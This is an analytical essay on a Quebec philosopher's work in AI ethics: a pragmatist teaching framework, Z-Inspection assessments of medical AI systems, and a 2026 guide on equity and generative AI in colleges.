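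The 2022 framework emphasizes the three features of pragmatism that Bruneault later presented in the abstract for his Tübingen talk. It contains no lesson plans, so the points below about classrooms are inferences.

*Anti-foundationalism* is the view that any belief may need revision and that no single principle can support all the others. A teacher who holds it would have students use both Kant and Mill to think about the hiring program, rather than deduce the right answer from one of them. Kant might draw their attention to how the employer treats each applicant, and Mill to the overall results. Students might also conclude that a principle needs rethinking. The framework calls for a theory that deals with the particular problems of AI without reducing them to one principle. It uses the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven's term for this, "mid-level theory".

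*Anti-dualism* means refusing to treat useful distinctions, such as those between fact and value or individual and society, as separate realities. It is a reason not to split a course into a technical half taught by a programmer and a moral half taught by a philosopher. The hiring program's training data contain managers' ratings of past employees. Each rating is a fact in the data, but it also records what a manager valued. Students who learn about data one month and values the next may miss that.

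*Anti-scepticism* is the view that doubt needs a reason. People can question any belief, but not all of them at once. A student who asks "who's to say what's fair?" therefore has to explain which claim about fairness is doubtful in this case and why.

In their 2022 article on law and ethics, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault explain that they want this last feature to keep people from abandoning moral theories if they conclude that none is certain. Without theories, people will judge each case *ad hoc*, with values they never justify. The debate may then shrink to what the public will tolerate or what the most powerful party wants.

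### The social perspective

In the 2023 paper, which they presented at a computer ethics conference in Chicago, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault use pragmatism against what they call the "social deficit" of moral philosophy. They argue that the classical theories focus on the individual making a decision and neglect the conditions that person needs to carry it out. AI ethics inherits this problem and adds a "socio-technical deficit" when it treats technology as neutral and studies it apart from society.

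One example in the 2022 framework is the question of whether to program robots to be Kantians, consequentialists or virtuous. This question applies the idea of an individual moral agent to machines, though most AI systems people meet, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, are nothing like individual agents. Published principles have a related weakness, which is that organisations often lack the structures to apply them.

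The authors find pragmatism helpful because it treats inquiry as something people do together. They combine it with critical theory, which studies how social arrangements, including apparently neutral ones, keep some people under the power of others. They rely on the Dewey scholar Larry Hickman, who lists eight points on which Feenberg, a critical theorist, has come close to pragmatism. For instance, Feenberg no longer dismisses technology as ideology, and he sees technical decisions as trade-offs between competing aims.

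The hiring case suggests why they want both pragmatism and critical theory. A recruiter, a manager and a vendor could hold an open-minded inquiry into the program and settle their differences without hearing from an applicant. A critical theorist would ask why the applicants are absent and who benefits from that. But critical theory lacks a method for reaching a decision, which pragmatism at least provides.

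The diagnosis is less convincing than the remedy. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault count John Rawls among the philosophers who helped repair the social deficit, but he built his theory on Kant and defended general principles of justice. That suggests philosophers can take institutions seriously without giving up the classical theories. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault also want every stakeholder to take part, including marginalised groups, but they don't say what should happen when an employer or vendor won't listen.

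### The contrast with 2012

In 2012, Bruneault wrote that settling the foundation of ethics was more urgent than in earlier ages because people now had so much technical power. He asked what an ethics would even be if its foundation was not ultimate. By 2022, he and his co-authors thought no one was likely ever to settle the dispute between the great moral theories, and they proposed starting from practical problems instead. He now treats that urgency as a reason to start without waiting for a foundation, rather than as a reason to look for one.

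Bruneault does not explain the change. Neither the framework nor the 2023 paper mentions Apel or the 2012 article. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault do return to Jonas in 2023. Following the philosopher Marc Maesschalck, they credit him with starting a "practical turn" in ethics and extending responsibility to future generations. They leave out his attempt to ground that responsibility in living nature, which Bruneault had considered the most interesting part of Jonas's philosophy. Bruneault wrote both later works with co-authors, so they may not show everything he believes.

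The 2022 framework also departs less from Bruneault's 2012 article than it seems to. He already argued against scepticism and dualism in that article, and even regretted that Apel had followed Peirce's own ethical conclusions only indirectly. Of the framework's three pragmatist features, only anti-foundationalism contradicts the earlier article.

One could try to reconcile the two positions by separating the rules of discussion from its results. Apel's foundation covers only the rules, and a pragmatist could revise all the results but would still need the rules to do so. This fits well with the dialogical component, in which students test their positions against those of others, and with the 2023 demand that everyone have a voice.

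But the pragmatists' fallibilism applies to the rules too. Bruneault could say that inquirers can't do without them at present, which is weaker than saying that nobody could ever reject them without self-contradiction. That would bring him close to the position he criticised in Habermas. This seems the most plausible reconciliation, but he would have to give up the word "ultimate", and with it the thesis of the 2012 article.

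Jonas's half is harder to reconcile with pragmatism, because a pragmatist inquiry begins with a problem that existing people face. It can lead them to care about their descendants, but it doesn't provide the independent reason for humanity to continue that Bruneault had looked for in Jonas.

### Grading a competence without fixed principles

Bruneault's earlier objection, that a rule telling people to discuss gives them no standard for deciding, can also be raised about teaching. Suppose two students work through the twelve dimensions, and one recommends keeping the hiring program with regular checks while the other recommends scrapping it. If no principle is fixed, it is unclear on what basis a teacher could judge one answer better, or either one good enough.

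In *L'éthique est-elle une compétence ?*, Supiot (2024) asks whether ethics is a competence and how teachers could assess it. Supiot cites a definition of competence as what allows a person to act or solve professional problems "satisfactorily" in a particular context. That definition is hard to apply to ethics without a standard for what is satisfactory.

Bruneault and colleagues give no grading criteria or levels of achievement, but they do list eleven more specific "elements", such as comparing moral theories and identifying the duties in a professional code. A teacher can test these fairly easily, but they mostly concern knowledge and analysis, which Bruneault and colleagues say are not enough. The definition is about acting responsibly in real situations, which a teacher rarely sees students do.

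In the 2022 article, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault answer the philosophical objection by arguing that fallibilism does not mean relativism. An inquiry, they write, starts from a theoretical background and must justify the norms it uses, even while it re-examines them. This rules out the idea that all answers are equally good, but it doesn't give teachers a standard for deciding what work should pass.

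The difficulty seems manageable for reasoning and dialogue. Philosophy teachers grade essays whose conclusions they reject, and one of the twelve dimensions requires students to set out the ranking of norms behind their position. A teacher can check whether a student has the facts right, has answered the best opposing argument and has considered the people affected. Even with fixed principles, teachers would need judgement, because students can apply the same principle well or badly.

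Testing sensitivity is a more serious problem. When a teacher hands out a case in an ethics course, students already know it contains an ethical issue, so the exercise can't show who would have noticed it unprompted. A better test might be to put the biased hiring data into an ordinary assignment in a computing or management course and see who raises it. The framework calls for modules in technical programmes, so it would allow such a test, but it doesn't propose one.

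### Evidence of use

There is little evidence of how teachers have used the framework. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault publicised it themselves. They presented their pragmatist approach to college teachers in the fall 2022 issue of the journal *Pédagogie collégiale*, in French and English, and Bruneault prepared the Tübingen talk.

*Pour une utilisation éthique de l'intelligence artificielle en éducation*, a May 2023 article, describes the framework as intended for companies that develop AI as well as for teachers and students, and wrongly attributes it to researchers at the Université de Montréal. Slides by Collin list it among ethical frameworks for AI in higher education, beside documents from UNESCO and the European Commission, though this doesn't show that anyone has taught from it.

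In an article on academic integrity, Laflamme and colleagues recommend AI ethics training for students, teachers and administrators. They defend a pragmatist approach and refer to "ethical, social, technical, and normative issues", which match the framework's four fields. The lead author is probably Sabourin Laflamme, who co-wrote the framework. If so, the article extends the framework's approach but isn't evidence that others have adopted it.

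No college is known to have formally adopted the framework, and no known course is based on it. Quebec colleges have developed training without it. *Miser sur la transdisciplinarité pour cerner les enjeux éthiques et sociaux* (Rosa, Poellhuber and colleagues, 2020) had already described an optional college course for students in all programmes. Dawson College's *A Student Certificate in AI Ethical Practices and Technical Insights* (2025) describes a certificate, supported by Champlain College Saint-Lambert, that covers ethics, prompting and responsible academic use. The notice, which states that 87% of students already use AI without formal training, does not mention the framework.

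According to the Montréal Declaration's *Integrating the Ethics of AI in Higher Education*, a related project in 2020 and 2021 held awareness and deliberation activities in 200 Quebec institutions and trained about 30 teachers. No comparable figures are known for the 2022 framework. Teachers may well have used it without publishing anything, since most course planning goes unpublished.

There is also no known study of whether students taught with the framework notice more ethical problems, reason about them better or act differently at work. The interviews and workshops are evidence that specialists helped shape it, but not that students learn from it.

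## Assessing AI systems and writing guides for colleges

In July 2021, two months after his article on how to think about AI ethics, Bruneault and 39 co-authors published an assessment of a working AI system. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) examines software that helps to recognise cardiac arrests during emergency calls. The group used Z-Inspection, a procedure for judging whether an AI system deserves trust, developed by an international network led by the computer scientist Roberto Zicari.

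Bruneault also helped to write *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Zicari, Amann et al., 2022), the network's account of its method. He is listed third of twenty authors, but the names after the first two are in nearly alphabetical order, so his place is little evidence of how much he contributed. No known source describes what he did in any of the assessments. He may well have been one of the ethicists who help the teams' doctors and engineers to spot moral problems, but this is a guess based on his being a philosopher.

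### How Z-Inspection works

Z-Inspection began when a group of computer scientists tried to apply the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI to a real system. They could test the software but not judge the medicine or the ethics, so they recruited people who could. Members take part as volunteers or as part of their research, and the systems' owners do not pay them.

The EU guidelines contain four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven more practical requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme had criticised this kind of list in 2021, and the network had a similar complaint. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed version of the 2022 report, notes that nearly a hundred sets of guidelines exist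 and that developers can do little with them. The EU's own checklist has many questions about cyberattacks, which were irrelevant to the devices the network assessed because none was connected to the internet.

An assessment has three phases. In the *set-up* phase, the team establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. It also decides which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine. Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20 people, including specialists in the field, programmers, lawyers, ethicists and a user representative. If an outside company built the system, its staff are not included in the team.

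In the *assess* phase, the owners present the system at a series of workshops, and the team works out scenarios of how people would use it and what could go wrong. Owners tend to control the account of how their system will affect people, so the team asks them for precise claims and evidence. Doctors, programmers, lawyers and others then form separate groups, and each group writes its report before reading the others. This keeps one profession's view from shaping everyone else's too early.

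At first the groups describe problems in their own words, so a radiologist who knows no moral theory can write that a score is hard to check. Later, representatives of the groups match each problem to the EU requirements it conflicts with and agree on a single list. They also look for conflicts between values, such as accuracy and fairness, using a catalogue of common conflicts.

In the *resolve* phase, the team makes recommendations that depend on how deep each conflict goes. Suppose a diagnostic program is less accurate for a minority of patients. If no design could serve both groups equally well, the owners face what the network calls a true dilemma, and the team advises them to say openly which trade-off they have chosen and why. If the gap instead comes from a lack of data on the minority, the remedy is to collect more. Sometimes the team can recommend a design that avoids the conflict.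 The network also advises owners to keep monitoring a system after its release, because its data, its users and medical knowledge may change.

### A lung score for COVID-19 patients

Bruneault also co-authored the network's largest health-care assessment. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) examines a deep-learning system built to support radiologists during the pandemic. The system uses an image of a patient's lungs to score how badly the disease has affected their different regions.

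More than 40 experts took part and found over 50 problems. One was that the system had so many interacting parts that nobody could easily trace a score back to the image features that produced it. The team matched this problem to three of the four EU principles. A radiologist who can't see why a score is high has trouble overruling it (autonomy), may miss an error (prevention of harm) and can't explain the result to the patient (explicability). The assessors also found that the system performed differently across patient groups and that patients had not given informed consent to its use.

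Different groups had described the same problem in different words, and the list of problems was too long for anyone to keep in mind. The team therefore wrote a language-processing program to group similar descriptions, then settled the final list by discussion.

An ethics group weighed the usual consent procedures against the need to train an algorithm quickly. It recommended a policy to protect patients' rights during a pandemic, when the harm to society is great and those rights come under pressure. The recommendation is sensible, but it leaves open the hard question of how far a hospital may relax consent when people are dying. It is also unclear whether the owners followed the advice. Vetter and colleagues describe getting owners to act on recommendations as an open problem.

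### Limits of a voluntary assessment

Vetter and colleagues describe their assessments both as independent and as self-assessments done with the owners. Each description is partly right, since the experts have no financial stake, but the owners request the assessment, supply the information and decide what to do with the results. An owner with something to hide can withhold information or never request an assessment. Volunteers also have limited time, and the team could not review the code or try to break into the systems.

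Vetter and colleagues are also inconsistent about who speaks for patients. They write that patient representatives filled the role of people affected by the system, but later suggest that future assessments would benefit from including them. This matters because, a year after the lung assessment, Bruneault was calling for all stakeholders to take part in inquiries about AI.

There is better evidence that the discussions can change a design. When the network helped develop a tool for dermatologists, two experts disagreed about it, both for good reasons, and the developers reconsidered the main goal of their system as a result. Evidence that patients fare better after a system is assessed would be more valuable, but none is known.

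Ménard and Bramstedt (2026), who both worked for the drug company Roche, criticise the whole approach in *Ethical AI*, a letter to a Canadian bioethics journal. They cite the 2022 report and object that "trustworthy AI" frameworks like Z-Inspection concentrate on technical reliability and quality control, and so miss larger moral questions. Their example is a program that recruits patients for clinical trials and passes over already under-represented groups because it favours complete data. But the lung assessors looked for and found a very similar problem. The network also added two requirements to the EU's seven, one of which is to avoid concentrating power.

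A stronger objection is that the procedure doesn't supply a moral standard. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't favor any of the rival theories of justice, and that a team could replace the EU principles with others without changing the steps. A team can show a hospital that accuracy conflicts with fairness, but someone must still decide how much of one to give up for the other. The 2022 framework for teaching ethical competence doesn't supply a moral standard either, although a team that reports to an owner can at least leave the decision and the blame with the owner.

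Others have since extended the method. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes its use in Korea, with an added human rights assessment, on a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends the method as a way to prepare to comply with the European law, though the network does not certify systems.

### LEN.IA and work with organisations

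Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme's laboratory, LEN.IA (Laboratoire d'éthique du numérique et de l'IA), does similar work in Quebec. Sabourin Laflamme presented the laboratory in June 2024 at an industry event at the video-game company Ubisoft in Montreal. The published summary, *Action IA* (2024), lists her as a co-founder. Bruneault may well be another, but no known source confirms this or shows when the laboratory opened, who runs it day to day or who funds it.

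The laboratory does basic research, trains people in AI ethics, helps organisations write rules for responsible use, and coordinates assessments of their AI systems. The assessments grew out of its work with Z-Inspection. The laboratory's training materials include the 2022 competency framework and a teaching kit that Bruneault, Sabourin Laflamme, Boivin and two others released in June 2024. The kit is the most direct sequel to the framework, which had no lesson plans.

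Sabourin Laflamme told the audience that several hundred AI charters and codes had so far produced limited effects. Another speaker, Antoine Congost of the Montreal research consortium IVADO, reported that few of the organisations that had signed the Montreal Declaration had noticed any change in their own structures. LEN.IA hopes to do better by working inside organisations, but Sabourin Laflamme named none of them in the summary. The main Z-Inspection assessments appear in open-access journals, but no comparable reports from LEN.IA are known.

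According to OBVIA's *Seven new research teams funded under the Innovative Projects Program*, the two are also co-investigators on IndustrIA, which Alexandre Marois of Université Laval leads. The team studies the ethical use of AI in highly automated manufacturing. It plans to recommend a competency framework for staff, according to OBVIA's *IndustrIA*. This would apply the approach of the 2022 framework to factory work.

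### Students and their phones

With the digital citizenship project, Bruneault moved from assessing systems to studying the people who use them. Quebec's education ministry and the society and culture branch of the Fonds de recherche du Québec funded it through a joint programme on digital technology in education. Besides André-Laurendeau and UQAM, the team had collaborators at three other colleges.

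Bruneault and Mondoux hypothesized that digital technology is everywhere in students' lives and that students access it mainly through mobile devices. They report that metadata from students' phones confirmed this and showed how important apps and notifications are. Phone data can show that students use their phones constantly, but it is hard to see how it could show that they prefer phones unless the team also measured laptop use, which the summary does not mention.

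The interactive stands also dealt with disinformation, the environmental cost of digital technology, the economic power of the large technology companies and how handling a phone affects well-being. Bruneault and Mondoux recommend adding talks, workshops and classroom activities, including some for teachers, and making the training a permanent part of college programmes. Making it permanent seems right even without figures on the stands' success, because a student who stops at a stand once is unlikely to change a daily habit. It would still be useful to know which activities worked before colleges made any of them permanent.

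### Reviewing research that uses personal data

In February 2025 Bruneault announced a guide for the ethical review of college research that involves AI or personal digital data. Such research needs approval from a research ethics board, a committee that protects the people researchers study. In *Les comités d'éthique de la recherche en milieu collégial*, Masella, Dupras and Marceau (2024) identified the boards' resources and the review of projects that fall under several authorities as priorities for the colleges.

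No published account of the guide's questions is known, but Bruneault's phone study illustrates why a board might want such a guide. The times at which someone unlocks a phone may reveal when that person sleeps, and a list of apps may reveal a religion, an illness or a sexual orientation, though such metadata can look harmless because they contain no messages. A board would need to ask whether the students understood what the data could reveal when they agreed to take part, and whether they felt free to refuse if the researcher taught at their college. It would also need to ask who could connect the data to a name and when the team would delete them. Because the study involved people from several colleges and a university, someone would have to determine which institution's board should decide.

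### The 2026 guide: unequal access, use and skills

Bruneault's latest known work is the January 2026 guide to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). Boivin and colleagues wrote it for college and university administrators, programme heads and teachers. It covers only the effects on students in teaching, learning and assessment, so it leaves out teachers' working conditions and the environment. Boivin and colleagues concentrate on risks because they think other writers have focused more on the benefits.

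They first define equity as a feeling or perception of justice, which is odd because a student can feel fairly treated and be wrong. More usefully, they then distinguish equity, which adapts support to each person's needs, from formal equality, which gives everyone the same resources.

The first theme is access. To benefit from generative AI, a student needs a decent computer, a fast connection and sometimes a subscription. The authors imagine two universities that both encourage its use. The richer one pays for a powerful model that can compare large numbers of scientific articles, while students at the poorer one use free versions that make more mistakes. Two similar groups of students may then get different results for reasons unrelated to their work.

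Access to the same model does not remove the gap, because students also need to know when its answers are likely to mislead them. Teachers need training too. In another example, one teacher gets workshops and technical support, while a colleague learns alone in the evenings and gives students vague rules. The authors recommend that institutions provide all students with tools of comparable quality, that the college and university network buy them jointly, and that teachers receive organised support.

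The authors are more cautious than many advocates about AI tools for students with disabilities. Speech recognition and automatic transcription can help, but they work better for some users than for others, and a college might treat them as a reason to cut human help. In one example, an AI assistant meant to organise the work of a student with ADHD sends so many reminders and suggestions that he can't concentrate. They recommend testing whether each tool helps the people it is for. They also warn against "techno-ableism", the philosopher Ashley Shew's term for presenting technology as the way to repair disabled people instead of changing the conditions that exclude them.

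The authors present these invented examples as illustrations. The examples show how inequality could arise, but not how often it does in Quebec colleges or how large the effect is.

### Unreliable and uniform answers

The second theme is the quality of information. A student who doesn't know that AI systems sometimes invent references may fail an assignment by not checking them, so the mark partly measures skill at catching the system's errors. The authors also argue that models trained mostly on Western, English-language material tend to reproduce its assumptions. In their example, a student asks how economists analyse growth and the environment and gets a fluent summary of carbon pricing and innovation that omits degrowth and feminist or decolonial approaches.

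They recommend that teachers explain these limits, have students consult several sources and ask what an answer leaves out. This is good advice, but teachers still have to decide which omissions matter, since every summary leaves out most of what people have written. A standard textbook might omit degrowth too.

They also want teachers to use technical language, such as saying that a system "processed" a request rather than "understood" it, so that students don't trust the system too much. The concern about trust is reasonable, but they support it with the claim that these systems have no real understanding because they predict words from probabilities. Philosophers dispute that inference, and a teacher can warn students about errors without settling the dispute.

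### Cheating and assessment

The strongest evidence concerns software meant to detect AI-written text. Several cited studies examine its errors, including research showing that detectors may wrongly flag work by people writing in a second language. A detector gives a probability without reasons, so an accused student has little to respond to.

Even a small error rate can mean that many of the students a detector flags are innocent. Suppose 20 of 200 students submit essays written by AI. If a detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 180, which is 9 students, then more than a third of the 25 students it flags are innocent.

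The authors recommend that teachers state which uses of AI they allow for each task, and that they ask a student how the work was done before deciding whether it broke the rules. They also ask institutions for proportionate procedures and an impartial appeal. Talking with the student is fairer than relying on a detector, but it may favour students who speak confidently. The authors also don't say how much evidence a teacher needs. This matters because teachers who require proof will miss some cheating, which disadvantages honest students, while those who act on suspicion will punish some students who did nothing wrong.

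Changing the assignment also has drawbacks. If a teacher replaces an essay with an oral presentation, students with anxiety or difficulty speaking may do worse, while others still use AI to prepare their slides. The authors ask teachers to consider which students each format disadvantages, but they don't rank the formats. Mixing several formats in a course seems best, since no group then faces its weakest format every time, but it means more work for the teacher.

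Teachers may also want to use AI for grading. The authors think it can't replace human judgement, partly because it may mark down unconventional but rigorous writing. They recommend telling students whenever a teacher uses it, but don't specify how much grading a teacher may delegate.

### Learning, privacy and the right to refuse

The last theme is how AI fits into a course. The authors' basic rule is that teachers should start from what students are supposed to learn and use AI only if it contributes to that. They cite research linking excessive use to weaker critical thinking and less intellectual curiosity, but acknowledge that AI helps learning in some settings. They expect the gap between students to widen, because those who already think critically will question AI's answers while others copy them.

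They therefore ask teachers to specify which mental tasks students must do themselves. This is one of the hardest choices in the guide, and it has no general answer. A philosophy student should probably learn to summarise an argument unaided, while a nursing student might reasonably use AI to summarise an article and spend more time on its clinical use. They also recommend keeping discussions and human feedback, which matter most to students who arrive without friends or family experience of university. In one of their examples, an international student loses her main chance to meet people when a teacher replaces group work with a chatbot.

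On privacy, they recommend tools with strong data protection and a right to refuse, so that no student has to create an account or upload work to a company's system. In their example, a teacher asks students to get preliminary feedback from an AI tool, and students who decline because they worry about how the company will use their data receive less help and may get lower marks. A right to refuse does little for these students unless the teacher offers feedback of similar value, and the authors don't say who will find the time to give it.

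### Public positions on AI and regulation

No known interview, talk or op-ed from 2025 or 2026 gives Bruneault's own position on generative AI in teaching or on regulation. The best evidence on teaching is the co-written 2026 guide, which opposes adopting AI merely because it is available or efficient but doesn't call for a ban.

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme argued in 2022 that the law cannot replace ethics. Vetter and colleagues took the same view of the EU's AI law in 2023, and expected it to leave open whether AI is the right solution to a given problem. Sabourin Laflamme repeated the argument at the 2024 industry event. None of these statements shows how strict Bruneault thinks the law should be, or whether he would support a pause or a ban on any kind of system.
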